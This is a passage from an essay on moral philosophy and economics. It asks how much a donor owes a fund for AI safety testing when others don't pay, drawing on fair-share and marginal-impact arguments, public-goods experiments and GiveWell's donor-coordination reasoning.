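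But people can drop out of the new group too. If 2,000 of the 4,000 refuse to give more than $1,000, the other 2,000 have to pay $4,000 each. If only 500 are willing to pay extra, they owe $13,000 each. Cullity accepts this and concludes that repeated regrouping takes us back to the Extreme Demand, so anyone who wants to avoid that needs to limit giving by something other than a fair share.

Murphy could avoid the regrouping by calculating shares once and never revising them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think he does, and object that any moment he picks would be arbitrary. If one adult reaches the pond at 10:05 and another twenty seconds later, it is unclear when to start dividing up the children. They also point out that duties must depend on what others actually do, since if one adult saved all ten children, it would be absurd to say that the other nine still had to save one each.

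The compliance condition only sets a maximum, so the second objection isn't decisive. Ruth's duty could shrink when others do more and still not grow when they do less. The timing problem is more serious. Murphy compares what people owe now with what they would owe if everyone complied "from now on," which suggests that the starting point moves forward as time passes. But once the man at the pond has driven away, he can't comply in time, so even full compliance from now on would require the woman to save the second child. On that reading, the condition exempts her from saving the second child only while the man is still close enough to turn back.

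All these arguments are strongest when someone is in terrible danger and helping requires a fairly small sacrifice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say that unfairness is unlikely to cancel a duty to help in such cases, but their claim allows for it to matter when less is at stake. If the fund's missing $6 million would pay for tests that could prevent a disaster, Ruth's position is a bit like that of the woman at the pond. If the money would mostly pay for a nicer interface, Ruth could reasonably say that she has done her part.

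### What the people who walk away owe

Finley agrees with Murphy that the woman at the pond carries an unfair burden, but blames the man rather than the principle that tells her to go back. The man has wronged the child he should have saved. He has also wronged the woman by leaving his share of the work to her, which Finley calls burden dumping. He has still wronged her even if she saves both children and nobody is hurt. The philosopher Per Bauhn similarly argues that people with a special duty to rescue a child are responsible both for not helping and for leaving the rescue to somebody else.

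On this view, Ruth should cover at least some of the gap, and she can complain about the people who left it. Finley doesn't say how much a giver has to cover. But a rescuer who stops at her own share when she could easily do more wrongs the people she leaves behind, which Miller denies.

Finley's main real-world example is Italy's naval rescue programme in the Mediterranean, which began after a migrant ship sank off Lampedusa in 2013 and more than 300 people died. Finley credits the programme with about 200,000 rescues in the year it operated. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help pay for it, and the other members seemed to accept that they owed Italy something. Their response makes sense if countries that leave rescues to others wrong the rescuers as well as the migrants.

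Any one person who doesn't contribute can say that their refusal made no difference. Finley imagines six drowning children and three adults, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones argues that she burdened no one, because even if she had helped, Smith would still have refused and the first adult would still have had to save three.

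Finley answers with an idea that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed for voting. Everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decided it. In the same way, everyone who wrongly holds back contributes to the burden on those who help. Jones, who wasn't willing to help at all, would have a better excuse if she had been ready to save her two children and something had stopped her.

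But some of the 6,000 people who pay the testing fund nothing may not have dumped a burden on Ruth. Finley thinks people usually have some choice about which rescue efforts to support. If France does its fair share by helping Bulgaria, rather than Italy, with refugees, Italy has no complaint against France. Similarly, someone who gave a fair share to malaria prevention hasn't dumped a burden on Ruth, though they may still be free riding if they use the fund's tools every day.

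### Whether givers can ask for their money back

If people who refuse to pay wrong those who cover for them, it seems they should repay them. Several philosophers on both sides of the debate accept something like this. Miller thinks the person who swims out in place of the lifeguard can demand that the lifeguard compensate them for any losses. The philosopher Anja Karnein, whose view Finley is inclined to accept, holds that the duty to take up slack is just as strong even when doing so is unfair. She thinks the unfairness counts against the people who left the slack, for instance when we work out what compensation they owe. Valentini thinks forcing someone to do more than their share can be justified when lives are at stake, but that this still wrongs them to some extent, and that ideally the people who did nothing should compensate them.

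Suppose all 4,000 donors to the testing fund pay $2,500, and the other 6,000 later admit they should have paid. They owe $1,000 each, or $6 million, which is exactly enough to refund each donor $1,500. Everyone would then have paid $1,000. The 6,000 couldn't complain that this is too much, because it's what they should have paid originally.

But the claim is much weaker here than on the beach. The lifeguard had accepted a job, while nobody assigned the 6,000 people $1,000 each. Some of them could reasonably prefer a different way of dividing the total, and some have good excuses. Each of the 6,000 also owes each donor only 25 cents, which is less than it would cost to collect. It would be more practical for them to pay extra next year so that the 4,000 can pay less.

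Ruth would also have no claim to repayment if she stopped at $1,000, because the people who needed the testing would then bear the shortfall. If she did get $1,500 back, she should subtract it from her total giving, since she would no longer have given up that money.

### People who can't pay or don't know

In the cases so far, the people who don't give are all refusing to. Miller specifies that the four people who turn away in his example know about the emergency, can help and aren't paralysed by fear. If fear had paralysed them, the fair division of the work would be different.

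Finley uses a similar test, taken from the philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin. People are to blame only if they had a fair opportunity to do the right thing, meaning that they could recognize what they should do and act on it, without duress or something similar getting in the way.

Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 can't afford to pay because of medical bills, 1,000 have never heard of the fund, and 3,000 refuse. The first group shouldn't count towards the 10,000, because nobody has a duty to pay what they can't afford. Without them, a fair share is $10 million ÷ 8,000 = $1,250. Ruth owes the extra $250 even on the fair-share view and has no complaint against anyone.

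The 1,000 people who have never heard of the fund are harder to classify. They could pay, and perhaps would if asked, so the obvious thing to do is tell them about it. If we leave them out until they find out, the share rises to about $1,429. If we count them because they are able to pay, it stays at $1,250, but then Ruth has to treat a shortfall caused by people not knowing about the fund like one caused by people refusing to give.

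Finley thinks that most people can easily find out about their duties to rescue others. This is plausible for famine relief but less so for AI testing, because informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much testing helps. Someone who has looked into it and honestly concluded that the fund is a waste of money may be mistaken, but accusing them of dumping a burden on Ruth would be unfair. She usually can't tell which of the 6,000 reached that conclusion honestly, so she can't know exactly what her fair share is.

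### Other ways to close the gap

Climate change raises the same problem for countries that cut their emissions while others don't. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) defend a duty to take up the slack against the objections that it is unfair and that it is ineffective. The second objection matters for donors too, because Ruth has much less reason to pay extra if other donors will respond by giving less.

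In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, Caney (2016) points out that when some people don't do their part, someone has to bear the shortfall. He lists six possible responses, including taking on other people's share, settling for a less ambitious target, and changing incentives so that fewer people hold back. He thinks the right response depends heavily on who is responding. It would be implausible to say that a Bangladeshi villager must cut her emissions to make up for others, but a rich American might well have to.

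Ruth therefore shouldn't assume that paying another $1,500 is the best way to help the testing fund. Persuading two of the 6,000 to pay their shares would raise $2,000. The fund could also run a smaller programme on $4 million, which may be fine if it drops its least useful tests. A donor who is struggling to pay $1,000 has a good reason to prefer these options, but Ruth, who earns $100,000, can't use them as an excuse for not paying more if they clearly won't work.

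Other people's refusal can also reduce what Ruth owes the fund. If $4 million is too little to produce any usable tests, her $1,000 would be wasted. Valentini says that justice doesn't require people to do their part in a reform when doing so would foreseeably be pointless because others won't do theirs. But people who keep that money are better off than they would have been, so they can have a greater duty of beneficence elsewhere. So Ruth could refuse the fund, but she couldn't simply keep the $1,000 if another good cause needed it.

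### $1,000, $2,500 or whatever is left

The views differ most clearly if we compare 6,000 people who refuse to pay with 6,000 who can't. The fund is short by the same amount in both cases.

| View | Ruth owes, if the 6,000 refuse | Ruth owes, if the 6,000 can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share of this fund | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Cullity's new group | $2,500, and more if other donors won't pay extra | $2,500, and more if other donors won't pay extra |
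| Singer's stronger principle | Whatever still does more good than it costs her | The same |
| Finley | $1,000 plus at least some of the gap, with a complaint against those who refuse | $2,500 if she can reasonably afford it, with no complaint |
| $5,000 limit, $4,200 already given | $800 | $800 |
| $5,000 limit, nothing given yet | $2,500 if other donors also pay it, up to $5,000 if they don't | The same |

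Miller is hard to place in the table because he ties the duty of rescue to direct encounters and doubts that it extends in any simple way to causes like global poverty. If his view did apply to the fund, Ruth would owe $1,000 as a matter of justice and might have a humanitarian duty to pay the rest.

Under a cumulative limit, Ruth owes the same amount in both columns, whether the other 6,000 people are selfish, poor or badly informed. Their behaviour affects how much the fund still needs, and so how quickly she reaches the limit, but not the limit itself. If she had given $3,500 elsewhere, she would have $1,500 left, enough for her share and $500 of the slack.

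A limit also stops the regrouping that makes Cullity's argument so demanding. Even if the bill for each willing donor rises from $2,500 to $4,000 and then to $13,000, Ruth never has to pay more than what is left under her limit. This lets Cullity reject fair shares without accepting the Extreme Demand. But if the limit is so high that it protects her from only the largest bills, other people's refusal can still cost her thousands of dollars. On Finley's view, Ruth can accept that she has to pay and still hold it against the people who refused.

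In the original case, where Ruth has $800 left, the limit creates a different problem. She pays $200 less than her fair share, so someone else has to cover that $200 or the fund goes without it. Another donor might accuse her of shifting a burden onto them. She can reply that she has given $4,200 to other causes. On Finley's account, that is a good answer if she has done her fair share of helping overall, but not if a fair share of all good causes came to $6,000 for someone on her income.

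## Whether one small contribution makes a difference

Ruth might doubt that her contribution would change anything, whichever figure she settles on. The fund needs $10 million, and her $1,000 is a ten-thousandth of that. If the fund would run the same tests without her money, she has no reason of beneficence to pay, and it no longer matters whether she has reached her limit or paid her share.

A gift can be worthwhile even if it is a tiny share of the total. Suppose a fully funded programme would reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people by one percentage point. That would save 10,000 lives on average, so a $1,000 gift that covered a ten-thousandth of the budget would account for one of them. Saving a life for $1,000 is a very good use of the money. But this calculation assumes that every $1,000 does the same amount of good, which often isn't true.

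### Dividing up the benefit

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined assumptions like this one in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics," a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The first mistake is to think that when a group does some good, each member has done an equal part of it. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells the two rescues Parfit uses against this idea.

In the first, rising water has trapped 100 miners. Four people are available, and their weight is enough to raise the lift that can save the miners. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. The miners will survive whether or not she joins, so if she joins, ten more people will die. Crediting her with a fifth of the rescue would wrongly favor joining, because her share would be 20 lives.

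In the second case, she is one of only four people who can raise the lift, and she could save 50 others by going elsewhere. Her quarter share of the rescue is 25 lives, so she leaves to save the 50, and the 100 miners die. She would have chosen correctly in both cases by comparing what happens when she helps with what happens when she doesn't.

Parfit noted in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that a share of the benefit is a safe guide only if one more gift adds as much as the average gift. Economists call what one more gift adds its marginal effect.

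Ruth may still think that $1,000 is her fair share of the cost, but she can't justify giving it by claiming credit for a ten-thousandth of what the fund achieves.

### Effects too small to notice

Parfit also thought that people wrongly ignore effects that are tiny for each person but reach a great many people. In one version of his best-known example, 10,000 men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and 10,000 people at its edge each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so one pint gives each man one extra drop, too little to notice.

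But 10,000 of these drops make a pint. Parfit thinks pouring a pint into the cart is as good as carrying it to one man, even though only the second feels like helping somebody. He suspects the same feeling draws donors to charities that match them with a particular child, though such schemes waste more money on administration.

Critics reply that a man's thirst isn't any better if it doesn't feel any different. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference* (2011) argues that a series of small changes can't all go unfelt. It imagines a man wired to a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly raises the current by too little to feel. The man says he isn't in pain when every switch is off, but says he is when they are all on. At least one switch must therefore change his answer, and anyone who flips a switch might be flipping that one. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has objected to Kagan's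 argument, while Barnett's *No Free Lunch* defends the view that even the tiniest contributions matter.

Donors to a testing fund can mostly ignore the dispute over whether imperceptible benefits count. Testing reduces the chance of an accident, and that reduction is worth having even if nobody notices it. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) thinks it is plausible, though mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not at all plausible to say that a very tiny chance is no chance.

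### A 1% chance of paying for a study

Tiny chances matter most when money is useful only in large amounts. A threshold good is one that people get only once contributions reach a certain total. If the testing fund buys studies that cost $100,000 each, and half a study is worthless, most gifts of $1,000 change nothing.

If everyone gives $1,000 and Ruth has no idea how many others will give, the fund could have anything from $0 to $99,000 left over after its last complete study. Her gift pays for another study only if the amount is $99,000, which is one possibility in 100. The usual way to judge a gamble like this is by its expected value. She multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

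*(1% × one study) + (99% × nothing) = 1% of a study*

That is what $1,000 would buy if the fund could pay for a fraction of a study. The size of the block makes no difference. If the fund could only buy ten studies at once for $1 million, Ruth would have a 0.1% chance of paying for ten, which is also 1% of a study on average.

Kagan applies the same reasoning to shoppers. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so someone who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer on a factory farm. This average is the same for any crate size, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger by the same factor.

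Kagan points out that whether a donation makes a difference depends only on the total given, not on who gave last. In Ruth's case, the other 3,999 donors give $3,999,000, which pays for 39 studies and leaves $99,000 over. Her $1,000 completes the funding for a fortieth. Because the total is exactly $4 million, there would have been one fewer study without any one of the 4,000 donors. If 50 more people had given $1,000 each, there would still be 40 studies, and no single donor among the 4,050 would have made a difference.

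If Ruth knew these totals, she would know that an extra $1,500 from her alone would buy nothing. Kagan accepts this sort of result. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy the 67th without causing any more suffering. But Kagan thinks shoppers almost never know that much.

Some people will still find a 1% chance too small to bother with. In a collection from the Institute for Futures Studies (2024), Hormio argues that we should judge patterns of contribution over time instead of single acts. If Ruth gives $1,000 a year for 40 years, and each gift has a separate 1% chance of paying for a study, she has about a one in three chance of paying for at least one.

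### Why the chance can be far smaller

Donors rarely know the exact total in advance, but they often know roughly what it will be. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) argues that this rough knowledge is enough to undermine Kagan's reasoning.

In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so crossing that threshold would lead to 5,000 more shirts. On Kagan's reasoning, each sale should lead to about one more shirt on average. In fact it leads to almost none, because there is practically no chance that Richard will sell exactly 18,001.

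The gap between normal sales and the threshold is a buffer. Budolfson thinks that meat supply chains have buffers at every stage, and that these buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. An estimate of 1 in 25 is reasonable only for someone with no idea how close sales are to the threshold.

This is a good objection to Kagan's general argument, but it applies less to charities than to shops. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's paper shirts fall apart after a month, so he can't keep the unsold ones. The testing fund can save its money, so $50,000 left in December can go towards a study in January. A fund that raises $4 million a year can pay for a study about every nine days, and an extra $1,000 would bring each later study forward by about two hours. A buffer permanently cancels a gift's effect only if the fund wastes its surplus or somebody else gives less in response.

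The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a different reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He thinks the best reasons for calling one person's act pointless usually apply to the group's act too. In the shirt example, even 2,000 extra customers wouldn't change how many shirts Richard prints. But 5,000 would, and each of them could still be nearly certain of making no difference. So Chappell's reply works only for groups too small to get past the buffer.

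### Researcher hours and a half-built platform

The effect of Ruth's $1,000 depends heavily on what the fund buys. If the fund pays researchers $100 an hour, her gift buys ten more hours of work, however much others give. Parfit compares such cases to a water cart that never fills up, so every pint reaches the men.

Now suppose the fund is building a testing platform that costs $10 million and is useless unless finished. If other donors reliably give about $4 million, Ruth has almost no chance of completing it. But suppose she expects them to give between $8 million and $12 million, with every total in that range equally likely. A $1,000 gift from her then has a 1 in 4,000 chance ($1,000 ÷ $4 million) of completing the platform. If the platform is worth the $10 million it costs, that chance is worth $2,500.

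| What the fund buys | What others give | What Ruth's $1,000 adds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher hours at $100 each | Any amount | 10 hours |
| Studies at $100,000 each | She has no idea | 1% of a study |
| A $10 million platform | About $4 million | Almost nothing |
| A $10 million platform | $8 million to $12 million | 1/4,000 of a platform |

So a small gift towards a lumpy good can be worth far more than the average gift, or it can be worth nothing. Before she gives, Ruth should find out how close the fund is to its target and what it will do with the money if it falls short.

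### What falling returns do to a late gift

Even researcher hours aren't equally useful, because a sensible fund runs its best tests first. Suppose the number of serious faults it finds in a year is

*10 × √(budget in millions of dollars)*

It then finds 10 faults with $1 million, 20 with $4 million and about 32 with $10 million. At $4 million, it has found an average of 0.005 faults per $1,000 spent, but another $1,000 finds only about 0.0025. At $10 million, another $1,000 finds about 0.0016.

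A charity that advertises its average cost per fault would therefore look twice as good to a new donor as it really is. When Ruth compares the fund with a malaria charity, she should use the figure for the next $1,000.

That figure applies to early donors too. If the others will give the same amount whatever Ruth does, her gift adds as much to the year's total in January as it would in December. Each of the 4,000 donors adds about 0.0025 to the number of faults found. These figures sum to 10, although the donors together find 20, because each figure measures the loss if only one person dropped out. The loss if all 4,000 dropped out would be much more than 4,000 times as large.

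Falling returns also affect whether Ruth should give more when others give less. With the fund at $4 million, her next dollar helps researchers find nearly 60% more faults than it would if everyone had paid. With the platform, other people's refusal to pay can make her money useless. The argument for making up the shortfall is therefore much stronger for researcher hours than for a platform that is far short of its target.

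### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to whether the outcome happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that people sometimes see their vote as real progress towards a result without imagining that it will decide the election. She thinks they are right about something important.

On her account, a gift can help if, when the donor gives it, the project might still fail partly because too few people gave and might still succeed partly because enough people did. If the fund has raised $4 million by March and could still reach $10 million by December, Ruth's $1,000 can help build the platform, even if no single gift will determine whether it gets built.

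Some contributions clearly don't help. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. Whatever the others put in, the quarter can't buy another bar, so Nefsky thinks the third person has no moral reason to add it just to take part. She also imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for thirsty men, where Bill Gates has set up a machine that will fill the cart however much they pour in, so their pints wouldn't get the men any more water.

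Nefsky uses the quarter to argue that taking part can't be a sufficient reason to contribute. If it were, someone at the edge of the desert could pour in one drop and keep the rest of the pint. Ruth could similarly take part by giving the fund $1, so anyone who thinks she owes $1,000 needs a reason for the other $999.

Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping*, argues that Nefsky's own account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we do have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. A more practical problem for donors is how much weight to give to helping. Ruth may have to choose between helping to build a platform that will probably fail and giving $1,000 to a malaria charity, where it will almost certainly do some good. Knowing that her gift would help with the platform doesn't tell her which to choose. Nye (2024) argues that reasons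 to contribute, including reasons of fairness, must be in proportion to the expected benefit. If so, Ruth would have to go back to estimating probabilities.

### When Ruth might still owe a share

If Parfit and Kagan are right, beneficence requires only effective giving. When another $1,000 would do almost nothing for the fund, Ruth should give it to a cause where it would do more good, even if she hasn't paid her share. A cumulative limit fits with this advice because it doesn't tie her money to any one project.

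Budolfson, by contrast, thinks people often ought to cooperate even when their own part has almost no expected effect, and that consequences can't explain why. Fair play, the bus passenger's reason to pay the fare, could explain it for people who use the tools. In *Participatory Moral Reasons*, Cullity (2023) defends the broader idea that when other people are conducting a worthwhile joint activity, there is a reason to join in. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Cullity thinks he is normally required to pick up his litter, but if it blows down the beach just as he gets an emergency phone call, he should deal with the emergency.

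Anyone who won't contribute on the same terms as everyone else has to be able to say why. "Nobody will miss my $1,000" is a poor reason, because all 10,000 people could say the same. "My $1,000 will do far more good at a malaria charity" is much better, at least from someone who then sends the money there. It is less convincing from a developer who uses the tools every day and could afford both.

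Even a regular user has little reason to pay towards a platform that is certain to fail, because the money would achieve nothing. If a wealthy donor has promised to cover any shortfall, the platform will get built either way, and the main effect of Ruth's $1,000 is to save that donor $1,000.

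## How groups and donors divide the cost

A wealthy donor who promises to cover any shortfall gives everyone else a good reason to keep their money. The donor could instead offer to match other people's gifts, or to pay half the cost and no more. Which promise raises the most depends on how people react to each other's giving, which economists have studied in laboratory experiments for decades.

### Why people give less over time

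In a standard public-goods game, four people each get 20 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each of them privately decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the one who put it in. A player who puts in g tokens therefore ends up with

*20 − g + (0.4 × the total in the pot)*

If all four put in everything, they each get 32 tokens, and if nobody puts in anything, they each keep 20. But a player who puts in nothing while the others put in everything gets 44, and the others get only 24. Like Sally with the radio station, each player does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

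Real players are more generous than that. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments found that people usually put in 40% to 60% of their tokens at first, and less and less as they repeat the game. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt found that 73% of the 1,042 participants in 12 such experiments put in nothing in the last round.

In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), James Andreoni told players after ten rounds that they would start again, and their giving went back up. This suggests that the earlier decline wasn't simply due to players learning that giving cost them money, because they would still have known that after the restart.

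In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. The answer was binding for one randomly chosen member of each group, so exaggerating their generosity could cost students money. About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what others gave, and 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain point, then less beyond it.

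Most of the conditional cooperators also gave slightly less than the others' average, which is enough to make giving collapse. If everyone gives 80% of what others gave in the previous round, a first-round contribution of 10 tokens falls to about 1.3 by the tenth round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) followed 140 people through a repeated game and concluded that nearly everyone is likely to end up free riding, even though most aren't selfish.

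The basic pattern has held up well. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications of the 2001 experiment, with more than 7,000 participants. About 60% were conditional cooperators and just under a fifth were free riders, a smaller share than in Zurich.

Some experiments let players pay to fine those who gave little. This usually stops contributions from declining, but the fines cost money. Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Allowing fines consistently raised contributions, but the effect on what players took home ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether players could talk to each other was the best predictor of how well fines worked.

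In this type of game, most people give more when others give more, contrary to Cohen's worry that people will hold back if they know that others will cover for them. The testing fund would therefore probably do better to publicize its 4,000 donors than its 6,000 free riders. A letter complaining that 60% of people pay nothing might persuade some of the donors to stop giving.

### Games with a target

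The testing platform is a threshold good, so a better comparison for it is a game in which the pot pays out only if it reaches a target. Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000) compared such games by their step return, which is

*the good's total value to the group ÷ the amount needed to provide it*

If 10,000 people would each get $2,000 worth of benefit from a $10 million platform, its step return (total benefit divided by cost) is 2. Croson and Marks reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one, and in both they found that people give more when the step return is higher. That fits self-interest, but it also fits people being more willing to pay for something clearly worth the money.

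People might not contribute to a threshold good because they fear wasting their money, or because they hope to benefit without paying. Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986) tried to separate these motives in groups of seven, where everyone got a bonus if enough members gave up $5. Promising to refund the $5 if too few people gave hardly increased contributions. When everyone instead had to pay if the group succeeded, nearly 90% contributed, compared with roughly half in the ordinary game. Refunds have helped more in other experiments, especially when the target was hard to reach.

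*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, reports the experiment most like funding AI safety research. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group raised €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they faced a set risk of losing all of it. A fair share was €20, or €2 a round.

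| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 | Average raised | Expected money left after paying nothing, if the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73 | €36 |

A student who paid €20 in a successful group kept €20 for certain. At a 10% risk, students were better off financially if the group failed, so it isn't surprising that no group succeeded. At a 90% risk they were much better off if it succeeded, but half the groups still failed, mostly by a small amount. Suppose one student has €20 left and the group is €4 short in the last round. Paying the whole €4 may be unfair to that student, but it would leave them with €16, while letting the group fail would leave them with €2 on average.

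Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten play a game in which they could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money between them. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much was needed. When they knew only the range it lay in, they gave so little that a catastrophe was almost certain. Fundraising for AI safety as a whole is likely to face the same problem, since nobody knows how much is enough. A fund with a published budget for a particular set of tests should find it much easier to raise what it needs.

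### What student games can't show

Most of these players were students who stood to lose the price of a few meals. They started with equal sums, knew exactly what the shared good was worth and could see whether they had raised enough. None of this is true of donors to AI safety. The players also benefited from the pot, so the games test cooperation for mutual gain better than they test giving to help others.

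Some players may not have understood the rules. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play public-goods games with computers, which gained nothing from the players' generosity. Many players still gave more when the computers did. Some apparent conditional cooperation is therefore probably just people copying others because they aren't sure what to do.

But conditional cooperation does seem to matter outside the laboratory. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) ran a public-goods game with 679 members of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because those members spent more time on patrol. In an American public radio fund drive, Jen Shang and Rachel Croson (2009) found that callers gave about 12% more when they heard that someone else had just given $300.

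People may also underestimate how many others are willing to pay. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight climate change. Respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would. Because respondents didn't have to pay, 69% is surely too high as a forecast of how many would give. But conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give, will still give too little if they underestimate others' willingness.

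These findings can't settle what Ruth owes. Even if most people stop giving when others stop, that doesn't make it right to stop. But a fund can use the findings to judge which requests are likely to work.

### When one gift replaces another

In public-goods games, people mostly give more when others do. Economic theory predicts the opposite for donors who care only about a cause's total funding, because each gift from someone else leaves less for them to fund.

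In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986) modelled how much donors give to a shared good when each decides for itself. Suppose Foundation A has $10 million and Foundation B has $8 million. Each wants to add to a shared testing fund until the fund's total equals what that foundation has left for its own programmes. A then gives $4 million and B gives $2 million, leaving $6 million in the fund and $6 million with each foundation.

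Suppose $1 million now moves from A to B, so that each starts with $9 million. Each gives $3 million, which leaves both foundations and the fund with the same amounts as before. If the government instead takes $1.5 million from each foundation and gives the $3 million to the fund, A and B each cut their gifts by $1.5 million, and the fund still has $6 million.

A gift from outside adds a little more to the fund. If a new donor gives $3 million, A reduces its gift to $3 million and B to $1 million. The fund then has $7 million, only $1 million more than before. The other $2 million has in effect paid for A's and B's other programmes. By the same reasoning, Ruth's $1,000 would add only about $333.

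The complete offsetting in the first two cases depends on several strong assumptions:

- Donors care about how much the fund gets but not about who gives it.
- Everyone's money buys the same thing.
- Donors know what the others are giving and adjust their own gifts to it.
- Nobody loses more money than they were giving, and the same people give before and after the change.

The model also implies that if everyone has the same tastes, only the richest will give. In the example, neither Ruth nor a foundation with $5 million would give anything. Since millions of people on ordinary incomes do give, many of them must care about something besides the total given. Andreoni calls the satisfaction of giving "warm glow," and someone who gives for that reason won't stop just because a foundation has started giving.

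The evidence on offsetting is mixed. In a review by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers (2017), an extra dollar of government funding reduced private gifts by an average of 64 cents in laboratory experiments but increased them by an average of 6 cents outside the laboratory. The increase is perhaps because most donors don't know what the government gives, or because they take a grant as a sign that a charity is good. Offsetting is much more likely when a large donor studies a charity's accounts and fills any remaining funding gap.

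### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to the public, ran into this problem because it also advised a very large donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell's ideal solution was for them to be honest with each other and each pay half.

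That year, a real donor told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to get up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the $1 million towards its own target, it would have asked other people for less, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million, practically the same as without the donor's gift. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have got $7.3 million.

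GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, because it didn't want to punish the donor for being open. A reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two figures by how much money came from each side. With $3.3 million from donors who followed GiveWell and $1 million from the other donor, the target would have been about $6.5 million.

Another reader, Michelle Hutchinson, questioned whether Alice and Bob should split the gap at all. If they have similar values, Alice could fill the whole gap while Bob funds the next best charity they can find together. They would do just as much good, and neither would need to care whose money went where. Splitting matters to them mainly because they disagree about what to do with the money they save.

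### Funging, matching and splitting

By 2015, Good Ventures could have given more than $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three ways it could respond to smaller donors. It could wait until they had given and fill the remaining funding gap (funging), match their donations dollar for dollar, or pay a fixed share of the gap regardless of what they gave (splitting).

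Suppose a wealthy donor applies each of these rules to the testing fund, which needs $10 million and gets $4 million from Ruth and the other small donors.

| Rule | The wealthy donor pays | The fund gets | What Ruth's $1,000 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $6 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Matching, dollar for dollar | $4 million | $8 million | $2,000 |
| Splitting, half each | $5 million | $9 million | $1,000 |

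Funging is the only rule that guarantees the full budget. But once Ruth works out that her gift makes no difference to the fund, she has a good reason to send it elsewhere. GiveWell expected that most donors wouldn't notice this unprompted, but didn't want to rely on that. Its staff also thought that individual giving could grow a lot, and that Good Ventures might limit that growth by paying for everything.

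Matching gives Ruth the strongest reason to give, but it ties the wealthy donor's spending to other people's choices. It may also be less persuasive than one would expect from the arithmetic. Dean Karlan and John List (2007) sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American charity. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but offering three dollars for every dollar given worked no better than offering one.

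GiveWell chose splitting and set Good Ventures' share at 50%, though it admitted that the right figure was hard to know. It didn't want to base the share on a forecast of what individuals would give, because Good Ventures would then still be adjusting its giving to offset theirs, only less obviously. GiveWell made an exception for the most urgent needs, which came to $24.9 million and which it wanted Good Ventures to cover in full. It recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, the larger of that sum and half of a wider set of funding gaps.

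This is a lot like a fair-share view, in that Good Ventures pays its part and doesn't cover what others fail to give, except when too much is at stake, as in the pond case. But Murphy's reason is that people shouldn't *have* to do what others have left undone, while GiveWell's was that doing it would lead others to leave more undone.

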